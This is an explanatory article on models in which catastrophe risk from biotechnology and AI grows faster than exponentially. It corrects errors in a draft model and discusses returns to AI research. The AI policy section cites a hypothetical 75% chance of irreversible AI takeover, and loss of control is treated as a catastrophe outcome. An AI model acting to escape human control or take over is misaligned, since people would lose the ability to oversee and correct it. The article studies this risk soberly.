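# Faster-than-exponential growth models of technological risk: how they work and how plausible they are

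## What does it mean for technological risk to grow faster than exponentially?

In faster-than-exponential models of technological risk, the danger that technology will cause a global catastrophe rises at an ever-increasing percentage rate. Most of the discussion concerns biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) make a strong version of the claim, that the accumulated probability of a catastrophe will go from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings of technological capability. They assume capability doubles about every two years in both fields. Most of the danger would then fall within a single "dangerous decade", which they thought could start as early as the 2020s.

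Faster-than-exponential growth in risk affects when a society should act. If the danger is steady, each year of delay in taking precautions does about the same harm. If nearly all the danger falls in a few late years, precautions are most valuable when they are ready before the risk starts to climb, but at that point there is little evidence that they are needed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" of this kind for AI policy. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Institutions are also slow. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, compares them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

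An example from AI policy shows how a few months can contain most of the risk. In *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for deliberately pacing US AI development, the forecasting group AI Futures Project considers an illustrative 18-month period. It starts with AI that fully automates coding and ends with AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during this period is 75%. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model that borrows these figures, assigns three quarters of the total hazard to the last three months. The chance that a takeover has already happened is then about 29% after 15 months and 75% after 18, so a law that took effect in month 12 would still precede most of the danger. Neither source presents its figures as estimates, and Gan assumed the steep rise in hazard.

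### Capability, hazard and probability

Capability, written A, is a measure of what a technology can do. The apparent shape of progress depends on the measure chosen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) illustrates this with chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that capability is growing exponentially is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

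Definitions of catastrophe vary too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Shovelain and Turchin are mainly concerned with human extinction, and Gan with a loss of control over AI. An estimate for one of these outcomes is therefore of little use in estimating the others.

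The hazard rate is the chance per year of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. (Risk managers use the bare word "hazard" for any potential source of harm, which is a different idea.) The cumulative hazard, written H, is the hazard rate added up over time. The chance of having survived so far is e to the power of minus H, where e is about 2.718. The cumulative probability, the chance that a catastrophe has happened by a given date, is whatever remains:

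P = 1 − e^(−H)

At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the cumulative hazard after 50 years is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. The chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, which leaves a cumulative probability of 39%. This is less than 50% because the hazard in later years counts only if the earlier years were survived. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) does the same calculation by month, where 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The cumulative hazard and the cumulative probability are nearly equal while the hazard is small, but they diverge as it grows. After 300 years at 1% a year, the cumulative hazard is 3 and the cumulative probability is 95%.

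### Four kinds of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor every year and so has a constant doubling time. In super-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Two forms of super-exponential growth dominate the literature on technological risk. In double-exponential growth, the exponent grows exponentially, and the curve becomes extremely steep but stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth would reach infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

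In the table below, all four quantities start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Growth | Formula (t in years) | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Successive doubling times (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t/10 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 | 4 | 10, 20, 40, 80 |
| Exponential | 2^(t/10) | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 | 8 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |
| Double-exponential | 2^(2^(t/10) − 1) | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8 | 128 | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2 |
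| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 − t/20) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 20 | infinite | none | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |

Nobody expects a real quantity to follow the last row all the way to year 20. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat singularities as mathematical idealisations that signal a coming abrupt change of regime in nature. Ord makes a similar point about AI, that a hyperbola may describe much of the growth very well and still fail before the date of the singularity.

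On an ordinary graph, three of the four curves bend upward and are hard to tell apart by eye. A logarithmic plot, on which each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same number, separates them better. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, and linear growth flattens out. Double-exponential growth looks like an ordinary exponential curve. Hyperbolic growth also curves upward but becomes vertical at year 20. Johansen and Sornette plotted world population this way from the year 0 and found that it bent strongly upward until about 1970.

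Doubling times give the same information in numbers. At any moment the doubling time is roughly 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the relative growth rate, so a shrinking doubling time means a rising growth rate. World population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two, then 47 years to grow from two billion to four. *Imprints of log-periodicity in thermoacoustic systems close to lean blowout* (2022), a study of burners close to the point where the flame goes out, notes that the time taken to grow by any other fixed multiple would work as well.

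Calling growth "accelerating" does not establish that it is faster than exponential, because plain exponential growth also accelerates, and its acceleration increases too. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), which looks for increasing acceleration in AI, acknowledges that finding it is not sufficient to show that doubling times are shrinking. A single doubling time is not enough either. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) rejects the use of doubling times for anything except exponential growth, because projections from them would otherwise be meaningless. That is a fair objection to forecasting from a single doubling time, but comparing successive doubling times shows whether they are shrinking.

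Shrinking doubling times lead to a singularity only if their sum is finite. In the hyperbolic row of the table, 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The double-exponential doubling times also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to be finite. Ord gives a milder case, a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the growth would be super-exponential, but the quantity would never reach infinity in a finite time. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because the two super-exponential rows differ by less than a year at the second doubling.

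### Which quantity is growing?

A probability can rise very steeply for a while, but it cannot exceed 1, so it must eventually level off and cannot follow a double exponential or a hyperbola for long. The hazard rate and the cumulative hazard have no upper limit. For example, a constant hazard rate of 2 a year leaves a 14% chance of getting through the year.

A claim of "double-exponential risk" must specify which quantity is double-exponential. In their abstract, Shovelain and Turchin apply the phrase to the probability of catastrophe. In their simplest case with growth, however, the hazard rate grows exponentially, so the chance of survival decays double-exponentially, as an exponential of an exponential. This decay does not require anything to grow faster than exponentially. In human ageing, for example, the yearly chance of dying rises roughly exponentially with age after early adulthood,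 so the share of a generation still alive follows the same pattern.

The same arithmetic applies to the claim about "a few doublings". For the cumulative probability to rise from 5% to 95%, the cumulative hazard must rise from about 0.05 to 3, a factor of 58, or a little under six doublings. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, this takes nearly 300 years. If the cumulative hazard doubles every two years, it takes about 12 years. Ordinary exponential growth of the hazard is therefore enough to produce something close to a dangerous decade.

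Super-exponential growth shortens the passage by an amount that depends on where the curve stands when the danger becomes appreciable. Suppose the cumulative hazard is proportional to the curves in the table. A 64-fold rise from the starting value takes 60 years on the exponential curve, 28 on the double-exponential, and just under 20 on the hyperbolic. The next 64-fold rise takes another 60 years on the exponential curve, 9 on the double-exponential, and less than four months on the hyperbolic.

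Doublings of hazard match doublings of technology only if the hazard rate grows in proportion to capability. In that case, the passage from 5% to 95% takes about six doublings of technology. It takes about twelve if the hazard rate grows with the square root of capability, and about three if it grows with the square. The mathematics of growth doesn't determine which of these relationships is right, or whether any of them is.

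An infinite hazard rate does not always make a catastrophe certain. A hazard rate that starts at 1% a year and rises as 0.01/√(1 − t/20), one of the hyperbolic shapes that Ord lists, becomes infinite in year 20. But the cumulative hazard up to that date is only 0.4, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe only 33%, because the hazard rate is very high only briefly. If the rate rises as 0.01/(1 − t/20) instead, catastrophe is certain by year 20, although the cumulative probability is still only 45% a year earlier. Both are toy curves that would break down before year 20, but they show that knowing the hazard rate goes to infinity is not enough to forecast the probability of catastrophe.

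### From capability to catastrophe

Between a better technology and a catastrophe there are several steps. Capability grows. More actors become able to do great harm. Each of them has some chance of doing it, on purpose or by accident. Defences respond, and a catastrophe then does or does not follow. A capable actor here means a person, group or AI system able to cause a catastrophe, whether or not it would. If the actors behave independently and each chance is small, then roughly:

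hazard rate = number of capable actors × yearly chance that each one tries or blunders × share of those events that defences fail to stop

With 1,000 capable actors, a one in 10,000 chance each and defences that stop nine events in ten, the hazard rate is 1% a year, as in the 50-year example. If the number of actors doubles every two years and nothing else changes, the hazard rate also doubles every two years. But if the share of events that defences miss halves every two years as well, the hazard rate stays at 1%.

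Each factor is a separate empirical question. Shovelain and Turchin leave motives aside and assume that any actor with access to a dangerous technology has some small probability of using it dangerously. This keeps the model simple, but later actors may differ from early ones, so the average probability could rise or fall as the number of actors grows. They do treat control as a possible response, through licensing that limits access and enforced safety rules for those who have it.

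Defences may be the hardest factor to quantify. In Gan's models, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that scales down the hazard of every later AI system. How much protection a slowdown provides depends on how quickly the research lowers that hazard, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard.

The chain also separates the claims that technology accelerates, that dangerous actors multiply, and that the chance of catastrophe rises as a result, which people often treat as one. The AI Futures Project's example involves three companies, so the danger comes from what their systems become able to do, not from a growing number of actors. Falling prices could multiply the number of capable actors even if the technology improved at a steady exponential rate. Both could happen without raising the hazard rate if defences kept pace.

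## How do the models turn growing technology into growing risk?

The simplest models in this family began as answers to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life ought to be common in the galaxy and yet astronomers have found no sign of it. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, suggested that civilisations destroy themselves at about the time they reach space. A civilisation that has the computers to build rockets will soon use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and after that, Cooper argued, a single individual is enough to destroy it. Cooper treated this outcome as certain in the long run but gave no timetable for it.

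### A fixed number of actors

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supplied one. In this model a civilisation contains E capable actors, and each has the same small chance p of causing the final catastrophe in any given year. (Sotos writes a capital P, but a small p keeps it apart from the cumulative probability.) One actor gets through one year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, the chances multiply, once for every actor and once for every year:

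chance of surviving y years = (1 − p)^(Ey)

The exponent Ey is the number of actor-years, so 100 actors over ten years give 1,000. When p is small, each actor-year adds about p to the cumulative hazard, so the hazard rate is about Ep per year. The chance of survival falls to one half when the cumulative hazard reaches 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the median lifetime is about 0.7/(Ep) years. The mean lifetime is longer, about 1/(Ep) years.

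Shovelain and Turchin give an example with 100 groups, each with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which makes the hazard rate 0.1% a year. The cumulative probability of catastrophe reaches 10% after about a century, 50% after about 700 years and 95% after 3,000 years.

In this model, a civilisation's chance of surviving the next year is the same however long it has lasted, so each median lifetime halves the number of civilisations that remain. Sotos calculates that after 80 median lifetimes only one in 10^24 would be left. That would be enough to explain why we see no other civilisations, and Sotos compares it with the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads across the stars. With E informed by a count of biomedical publications, the model gives humanity a median lifetime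 of decades to centuries.

Sotos also gives a version in which E grows, but warns that it becomes nonsensical over long spans. For example, if 1,000 people were capable actors today and their number doubled every two years, they would outnumber the world's present population within 46 years.

### A growing number of actors

Growth in the number of actors is the starting point for Shovelain and Turchin, who think it unreasonable to hold the number fixed. A technological civilisation, in their view, either keeps developing or runs out of resources. As it develops, dangerous equipment gets cheaper and more people can afford it. They therefore let the number of actors grow exponentially:

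n(t) = a·e^(kt)

Here a is the number at the start and k is the growth rate, so the number doubles every 0.69/k years.

Shovelain and Turchin's paper is an unfinished draft. They stopped work on it in 2018, and Turchin later posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, which lists it under *Draft Amnesty Week*. The text still contains their queries to each other, and one equation consists of four question marks. In a note at the top, Turchin writes that he now considers AI and warfare with billions of drones larger risks than the others, but that the idea of "hyper-exponential" growth in the accumulated risk still holds.

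The draft contains two formulas for a growing number of actors. The first multiplies together each year's chance of survival, using the number of actors in that year. The second replaces E with n(t) in the formula for a fixed number of actors. In a comment beside the formulas, one author asks why the second would not be sufficient. The graphs and the table use the second.

With p = 0.00001, a = 1 and k = 0.5, the cumulative probability in the table rises from about 1.5% in 2020 to 37% in 2026 and 99% in 2030. Shovelain and Turchin call this steep rise the "dangerous decade". They set 2020 at year 10 of the model and describe the calendar years as illustrations only. For comparison, the table has a column for a fixed number of actors, where the probability is given as 95% after 100 steps. That looks like a misplaced decimal point, since the formula at the head of the column gives 9.5%, and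 in the text of the same draft the probability reaches 95% at 3,000 years.

### Correcting the sum

Substituting n(t) into the fixed formula wrongly treats all the actors who exist at the end as if they had existed from the start. In the draft's example, there are about 22,000 actors in year 20. The formula multiplies them by 20 years to get 440,000 actor-years, but the true total is about 44,000 because nearly all of the actors arrived recently.

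The correct method is to add up the hazard as it accrues. At time t the hazard rate is p times the number of actors at that time, or pa·e^(kt). Integrating from 0 to T gives the cumulative hazard:

H(T) = (pa/k)(e^(kT) − 1)

The draft's version amounts to H = paT·e^(kT). Once growth is well under way, this is too large by a factor of about kT, which is 5 in year 10 and 10 in year 20. The draft's other formula, the year-by-year product, is sound. In year 20 it gives 29% if one counts the actors at the start of each year and 43% if one counts them at the end, while the integral gives 36%.

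The draft also has a mistake in its growth rate. Shovelain and Turchin say that the number of actors doubles every two years, by analogy with Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), but k = 0.5 means it doubles every 17 months. Doubling every two years requires k = 0.347. The table below gives the cumulative probability in the draft and after each correction.

| Model year (draft's calendar) | Draft's formula, k = 0.5 | Correct sum, k = 0.5 | Correct sum, two-year doubling |
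|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2020) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 14 (2024) | 14% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 18 (2028) | 77% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 20 (2030) | 99% | 36% | 2.9% |
| 22 (2032) | over 99.9% | 70% | 5.7% |
| 24 (2034) | over 99.9% | 96% | 11% |
| 28 (2038) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 38% |
| 32 (2042) | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 85% |

Together, the two corrections move the 50% mark from the middle of 2026 to early 2039 on the draft's calendar. Neither date is a forecast, because Shovelain and Turchin made up the inputs. But correcting the algebra alone shifts the date by more than twelve years, which is longer than the decade the model was supposed to identify.

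The corrected figures also show that, in this version of the model, "double exponential" describes the chance of survival but not the probability of catastrophe. In the third column of the table, the probability of catastrophe grows about 2.7-fold every two years from year 10 to year 18, the same rate as the number of actors. Its rise from 0.3% to 6% is therefore no faster than an ordinary exponential.

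### How long the dangerous period lasts

The idea of a dangerous decade still holds after the correction. A cumulative probability of 10% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, and 90% corresponds to 2.303, which is 21.9 times as large, or 4.45 doublings. So if the number of actors grows exponentially from a low level and doubles every two years, the cumulative probability rises from 10% to 90% in about nine years.

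The accumulated probability takes 2.7 doublings to rise from 10% to 50%, but only 1.7 to rise from 50% to 90%. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, similarly assumes that the probability of advanced AI arriving at any one time rises exponentially, and describes the accumulated probability as a very steep logistic curve. This is only approximately right, because a logistic curve is symmetrical, while an exponential hazard gives a curve with a longer approach and a more abrupt end.

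The length of the passage, 4.45 doublings, doesn't depend on p or a. They affect only its date, and only weakly. A tenfold change in p moves the whole curve by ln(10)/k years, or about 2.3/k. Shovelain and Turchin noticed this shift on their graph, where it was about five years. With a true two-year doubling time, it is 6.6 years. They count this robustness among the model's main findings, and it is a real property of exponential growth, since a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings.

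The danger is concentrated in one decade only for a forecaster who knows p. Nobody has measured p, and plausible guesses could differ by far more than a factor of ten. Suppose that p is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in 100 million. The dangerous decade comes 20 years later with the lower value than with the higher one. The forecaster's cumulative probability of catastrophe would therefore climb to about 50%, stay nearly level for some ten years and then climb again.

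Errors in the growth rate change the results much more. If the number of actors doubles every four years instead of every two, the 50% mark moves from year 29 to year 54, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes 18 years. Shovelain and Turchin discuss one reason why k might be higher than the rate at which prices fall. The upper end of the wealth distribution in the United States roughly follows a Pareto law, in which the number of people above a given level of wealth is proportional to a power of that level. With an exponent of 1.59, which they take from the economic literature, halving the price of a device triples the number of people who can buy it. If prices halve every two years, the number of buyers then doubles every 15 months, and the rise from 10% to 90% takes under six years. But the law describes only the rich, so once most people can afford the device, further price cuts cannot keep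 tripling the market. Owning a device is also not the same as being able to cause a catastrophe with it.

Shovelain and Turchin also write in the draft that the probability would still grow very quickly if some of the exponential terms were linear. Even with the correction, this is true only if at least one term stays exponential. If the number of actors rises linearly from zero and the danger per actor, p, is constant, the cumulative hazard grows with the square of time. A probability that reaches 10% in year 50 then reaches 90% in year 234. If p rises linearly as well, the probability reaches 90% in year 140, so neither case has anything like a dangerous decade.

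### The comparison with human ageing

Adult death rates rise exponentially with age, a pattern actuaries call Gompertz's law after Benjamin Gompertz, who described it in 1825. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* (Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) fits this law to American men in the years 2010 to 2019. The fitted death rate at age t is α·e^(βt), with α about 0.000058 and β about 0.085 a year, so it doubles roughly every eight years. In the formula for the cumulative hazard, α replaces pa and β replaces k.

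For men, the same 4.45 doublings take 36 years. On the fitted line, 10% of men have died by the age of 59, half by 81 and 90% by 96. The same formula produces the dangerous decade, and the risk to an individual rises more gradually only because the doubling time is longer.

Shovelain and Turchin mention the resemblance and attribute it to a common cause. They describe old age as bringing a growing number of possible diseases, each of which becomes more dangerous as the body's defences weaken. Flietner and colleagues explain it differently. They model the body as a network of health indicators, each either healthy or damaged. An indicator is more likely to become damaged if its neighbours are damaged, and more likely to recover if they are healthy. Death occurs when two specific vital indicators are damaged at once. Over the relevant ages, the average damage in this network can grow roughly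 linearly while the death rate rises exponentially. The roughly linear growth matches biological evidence on how molecular damage accumulates with age.

As in that model, a hazard can rise exponentially even if none of its underlying causes does, provided that failures make other failures more likely. Steady technical progress therefore does not guarantee a steady level of technological risk. But the network in that model also repairs itself, and Shovelain and Turchin's model has no term for repair.

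The analogy doesn't support the numbers. Gompertz's law is based on the recorded deaths of very many people, while a theory of civilisational mortality has data from only one civilisation, which hasn't ended. Even for people, death rates follow the law's straight line on a logarithmic plot only from about age 40. At younger ages they are above the line, because of disease in childhood and probably because of risk-taking, suicide and war in early adulthood.

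### When each actor also becomes more dangerous

So far p has been constant, but Shovelain and Turchin argue that better technology also raises the chance that any one actor causes a catastrophe. The mildest way to include this is to let p grow exponentially too. The hazard rate then still grows only exponentially, at the sum of the two growth rates. If the number of actors and the danger per actor both double every two years, the hazard doubles every year, and the cumulative probability of catastrophe rises from 10% to 90% in four and a half years instead of nine.

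Shovelain and Turchin choose something much steeper, in which the danger per actor is an exponential of an exponential:

p(t) = b·e^(c·e^(dt))

This version of the model assumes that danger rises exponentially as the technological "distance" shrinks between what an actor can do now and what a catastrophe would require. It also assumes that progress in closing this distance is exponential, because the number of researchers grows exponentially and each contributes at a constant pace. Under these assumptions, the hazard rate grows as a double exponential, and the chance of survival falls as a triple exponential.

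For their graph they set b = 0.0001, c = 0.5 and d = 1, and report that catastrophe becomes almost inevitable within one doubling. The table below compares the draft's cumulative probabilities for this example with those found by adding up the hazard correctly. Time in the model starts in 2020 here, ten years later than in the previous case, which makes the two cases hard to compare in the draft's own table.

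| Years after 2020 | Number of actors | Yearly danger per actor | Cumulative probability, draft's formula | Cumulative probability, correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.4% | 33% | 2.8% |
| 2.8 | 4.1 | 37% | 99.5% | 20% |
| 2.9 | 4.3 | 88% | over 99.9% | 46% |

The spread of technology contributes almost nothing to this jump. There are about four actors when it happens, and each has gone from being nearly harmless to being more likely than not to end the world within the year. Shortly afterwards, at t = 2.91, the danger per actor passes 1, and the formula no longer describes a probability. The text contains an unresolved query about whether p should be written so that it cannot rise above 1. The problem matters a good deal because the reported jump to near-certainty happens in the last weeks before the formula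 fails.

If p(t) is read as a rate, which can exceed 1, instead of a probability, the rise from 10% to 90% takes a little over four months. But by the end each actor would be causing catastrophes at a rate of about five a year, which is hard to interpret when the technology's owners are among the victims. Shovelain and Turchin concede that an actor's internal controls would normally prevent the use of something almost sure to kill its creator. They reply that the early part of the rise may go unnoticed, or that actors may accept a known risk to get ahead of rivals. They cite the first nuclear test, where they say there were estimates of some chance that the explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and the scientists went ahead because they expected the Soviet Union to run the same experiment eventually. These arguments reasonably support a p above zero, but they don't justify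 the p close to 1 that the jump depends on.

### Adding up several kinds of risk

The last element in the draft is the number of different technologies that could cause a catastrophe. Shovelain and Turchin count about ten main types of hypothetical existential risk, most with subtypes, up from none before the nuclear age, and suppose the number is growing exponentially. This is the part with the four question marks, and they ask whether adding up the probabilities would be enough.

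Adding the probabilities of separate risks works only when they are small. Two independent risks of 60% each would add up to 120%. Multiplying the chances of survival, 40% by 40%, gives the correct result, which is a 16% chance of surviving both risks and a cumulative probability of 84%. Hazards can be added, however, so the total hazard rate is the sum of the rates from each technology, and the total cumulative hazard is the sum of the cumulative hazards.

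New kinds of risk therefore change the results less than one might expect. Having ten equally dangerous technologies instead of one has the same effect as multiplying p by ten, which brings the dangerous decade forward by 6.6 years if the number of actors doubles every two years. If the number of kinds also doubles every ten years while the actors in each still double every two, the total hazard doubles every 20 months, and the dangerous period lasts a little over seven years. The count of ten includes only dangers that people have thought of, so it could rise because more people are thinking about the subject.

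When the hazards grow at different speeds, the growth rate of their sum rises over time, which neither the draft's text nor its formulas bring out. The largest hazard has the most influence on that rate at first, but the fastest-growing one eventually overtakes the rest. A sum of ordinary exponentials is therefore slightly super-exponential, although its doubling time never falls below that of its fastest member. Human mortality has the same structure. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* fits a separate Gompertz curve to each cause of death in each country, for ages 30 to 85, with its own starting level and rate of increase. In technology, one fast-growing danger can likewise eventually outweigh several larger but slower ones. Shovelain and Turchin do expect growth rates to differ, with nuclear technology growing more slowly than biotechnology and AI.

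The models leave out interactions between technologies. Progress in one could speed up another, as it would if AI accelerated biological research, or one disaster could make the next more likely. With such interactions, the total hazard would no longer be the simple sum of the separate hazards, and most of the interactions the papers mention would make it higher.

### What the formula takes for granted

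The corrected formula is exact, but only if actors are independent, nobody improves the defences, the number of actors can grow without limit, and the doubling time stays the same.

The formula requires independence because it multiplies the actors' probabilities of failure together. But actors learn from one another, so a successful attempt or a published method could raise the danger from all of them at once. The same obstacle could also stop them all. If there is a 50% chance that the catastrophe is physically impossible, the cumulative probability can never exceed 50%, however many actors try.

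Defence changes the hazard's growth rate. Suppose that protective measures reduce the share of dangerous events that get through at a steady rate δ. The hazard then grows at the rate k − δ. If δ is half of k, a two-year doubling becomes a four-year doubling, and the dangerous decade becomes nearly two decades. If δ is larger than k, the hazard falls and the cumulative hazard approaches a limit. In Gan's model of AI development, a year of safety research in one worked case multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If researchers could repeat that every year, a hazard that would otherwise double every two years would instead halve every year. The 0.36 follows from chosen inputs, not measurements. Shovelain and Turchin's implicit value of zero for δ is also a choice, since they propose controls in response to their model but do not include them in it.

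The result is less robust than the draft claims if the number of actors has a ceiling. With a two-year doubling, the cumulative probability reaches 90% when there are about 0.8/p actors. For p = 0.00001 this is 80,000 people, which is not absurd. But every tenfold reduction in p multiplies the number required by ten, and at p = one in ten billion it equals the entire population of the world. If only people with rare skills qualify, growth reaches its limit much sooner. If the number of actors stops growing at 10,000, with p still at 0.00001, the cumulative probability is about 25% when growth ends. The hazard then stays at 10% a year, and the cumulative probability takes 23 years to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of nine. The size of the human population would not limit the number of AI systems that could act by themselves.

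The same reasoning shows that the first remedy on Shovelain and Turchin's list, stopping technological progress, is weaker in their model than it looks. Halting progress freezes the number of actors but does not remove any. If the freeze comes when the cumulative probability is 10%, at a two-year doubling, the hazard rate at that moment is about 3.6% a year, and it stays there. The cumulative probability reaches 50% some 16 years later. The world has in effect gone back to Sotos's model, with a large E. To bring the hazard down, somebody would have to reduce the number of actors or the danger from each, and these are the other remedies that Shovelain and Turchin propose. (They also suggest that a smaller catastrophe might halt progress before a larger one becomes possible.)

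How much a freeze helps depends on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes "state hazard", which accrues for as long as a dangerous technology exists, from "step hazard", which comes from moving to a more powerful one. The models of Sotos and of Shovelain and Turchin include only state hazard. Gan's baseline case for AI divides the total hazard equally between the two, and a freeze removes the step hazard for as long as it lasts.

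The constant doubling time is the one assumption that Shovelain and Turchin thought too cautious. They write that doubling times have been shrinking, from three years for electronics at the beginning of the twentieth century to one year for DNA sequencing in the 2000s and for neural networks in the 2010s. Those figures come from different technologies, so they are weak evidence that any single technology was speeding up. The draft has no equation for a shrinking doubling time. If the doubling time did keep shrinking, the rise from 10% to 90% would take less time than any fixed doubling time taken from past data would suggest.

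## Under what conditions would technology itself grow faster than exponentially?

Growth economists have a simple equation that can produce a shrinking doubling time. In it, the speed of progress depends on the capability already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the capability gained per year, k is a constant that sets the pace, and r is the returns exponent. When r is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. When r is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the speed of progress, so the percentage growth rate rises.

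### Solving the equation

If capability starts at A₀, the solution for r = 1 is the exponential A₀e^(kt). For any other r it is:

A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

Below 1, capability grows as a power of time. It follows a straight line at r = 0 and eventually rises with the square of time at r = 0.5. Above 1, the term 1 − r is negative, so the bracket shrinks as time passes, and capability becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. The date of this singularity is:

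t* = 1/((r − 1)g)

where g = kA₀^(r−1) is the growth rate at the start. Suppose capability initially grows at the pace of a two-year doubling, which makes g about 0.347 a year. The singularity then comes after 2.9 years if r is 2, after 5.8 years if r is 1.5, and after 29 years if r is 1.1. With r at 1.1, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. After four years capability has risen 4.4-fold, compared with fourfold on an exponential, so early data could hardly tell the two apart.

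The exponent r might also change when AI takes over the research. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes exponential growth while humans design AI systems and r = 2 once the systems match their designers. One illustration uses processor performance as a proxy for intelligence, doubling every 18 months, with humans initially a hundred times ahead. Machines catch up after ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the initial gap moves the date by only five years. The value of r after machines catch up matters more, but as Kendiukhov points out, it can't be inferred from the earlier exponential growth.

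### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplication. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β, which is above 0, represents "fishing out", meaning that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort.

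If the number of researchers is fixed, Jones's equation becomes the simple growth equation with r = 1 − β. Because r is below 1, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones explained exponential progress by arguing that better technology had supported an exponentially growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the systems use it. Letting A stand for that efficiency gives L = CA, and Jones's equation becomes:

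dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The returns exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, even if the number of chips stays constant. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 0.6 with a fixed human workforce and 1.1 with AI labour.

Ord notes that this describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, because A measures only how much research of a given quality the chips can do. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that such models let quantity substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

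### Estimates for AI software

Empirical papers usually estimate the ratio λ/β and, confusingly, also call it r. The ratio and the returns exponent both cross 1 where λ equals β, but they are different numbers. In the example above, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.25.

The ratio λ/β is easier to measure. While software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the condition as algorithms at least doubling in quality when research effort on them doubles and the number of chips stays constant.

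Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, surveyed methods for answering such questions and applied them to software, including chess programs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took up the question for AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They concluded that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, so that full automation could produce dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made estimates for several kinds of AI but warned that their measures of research inputs and outputs were very imperfect. Tadepalli compares these results with a new estimate and with one by Davidson and Tom Houlden:

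| Source | Type of software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI systems, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

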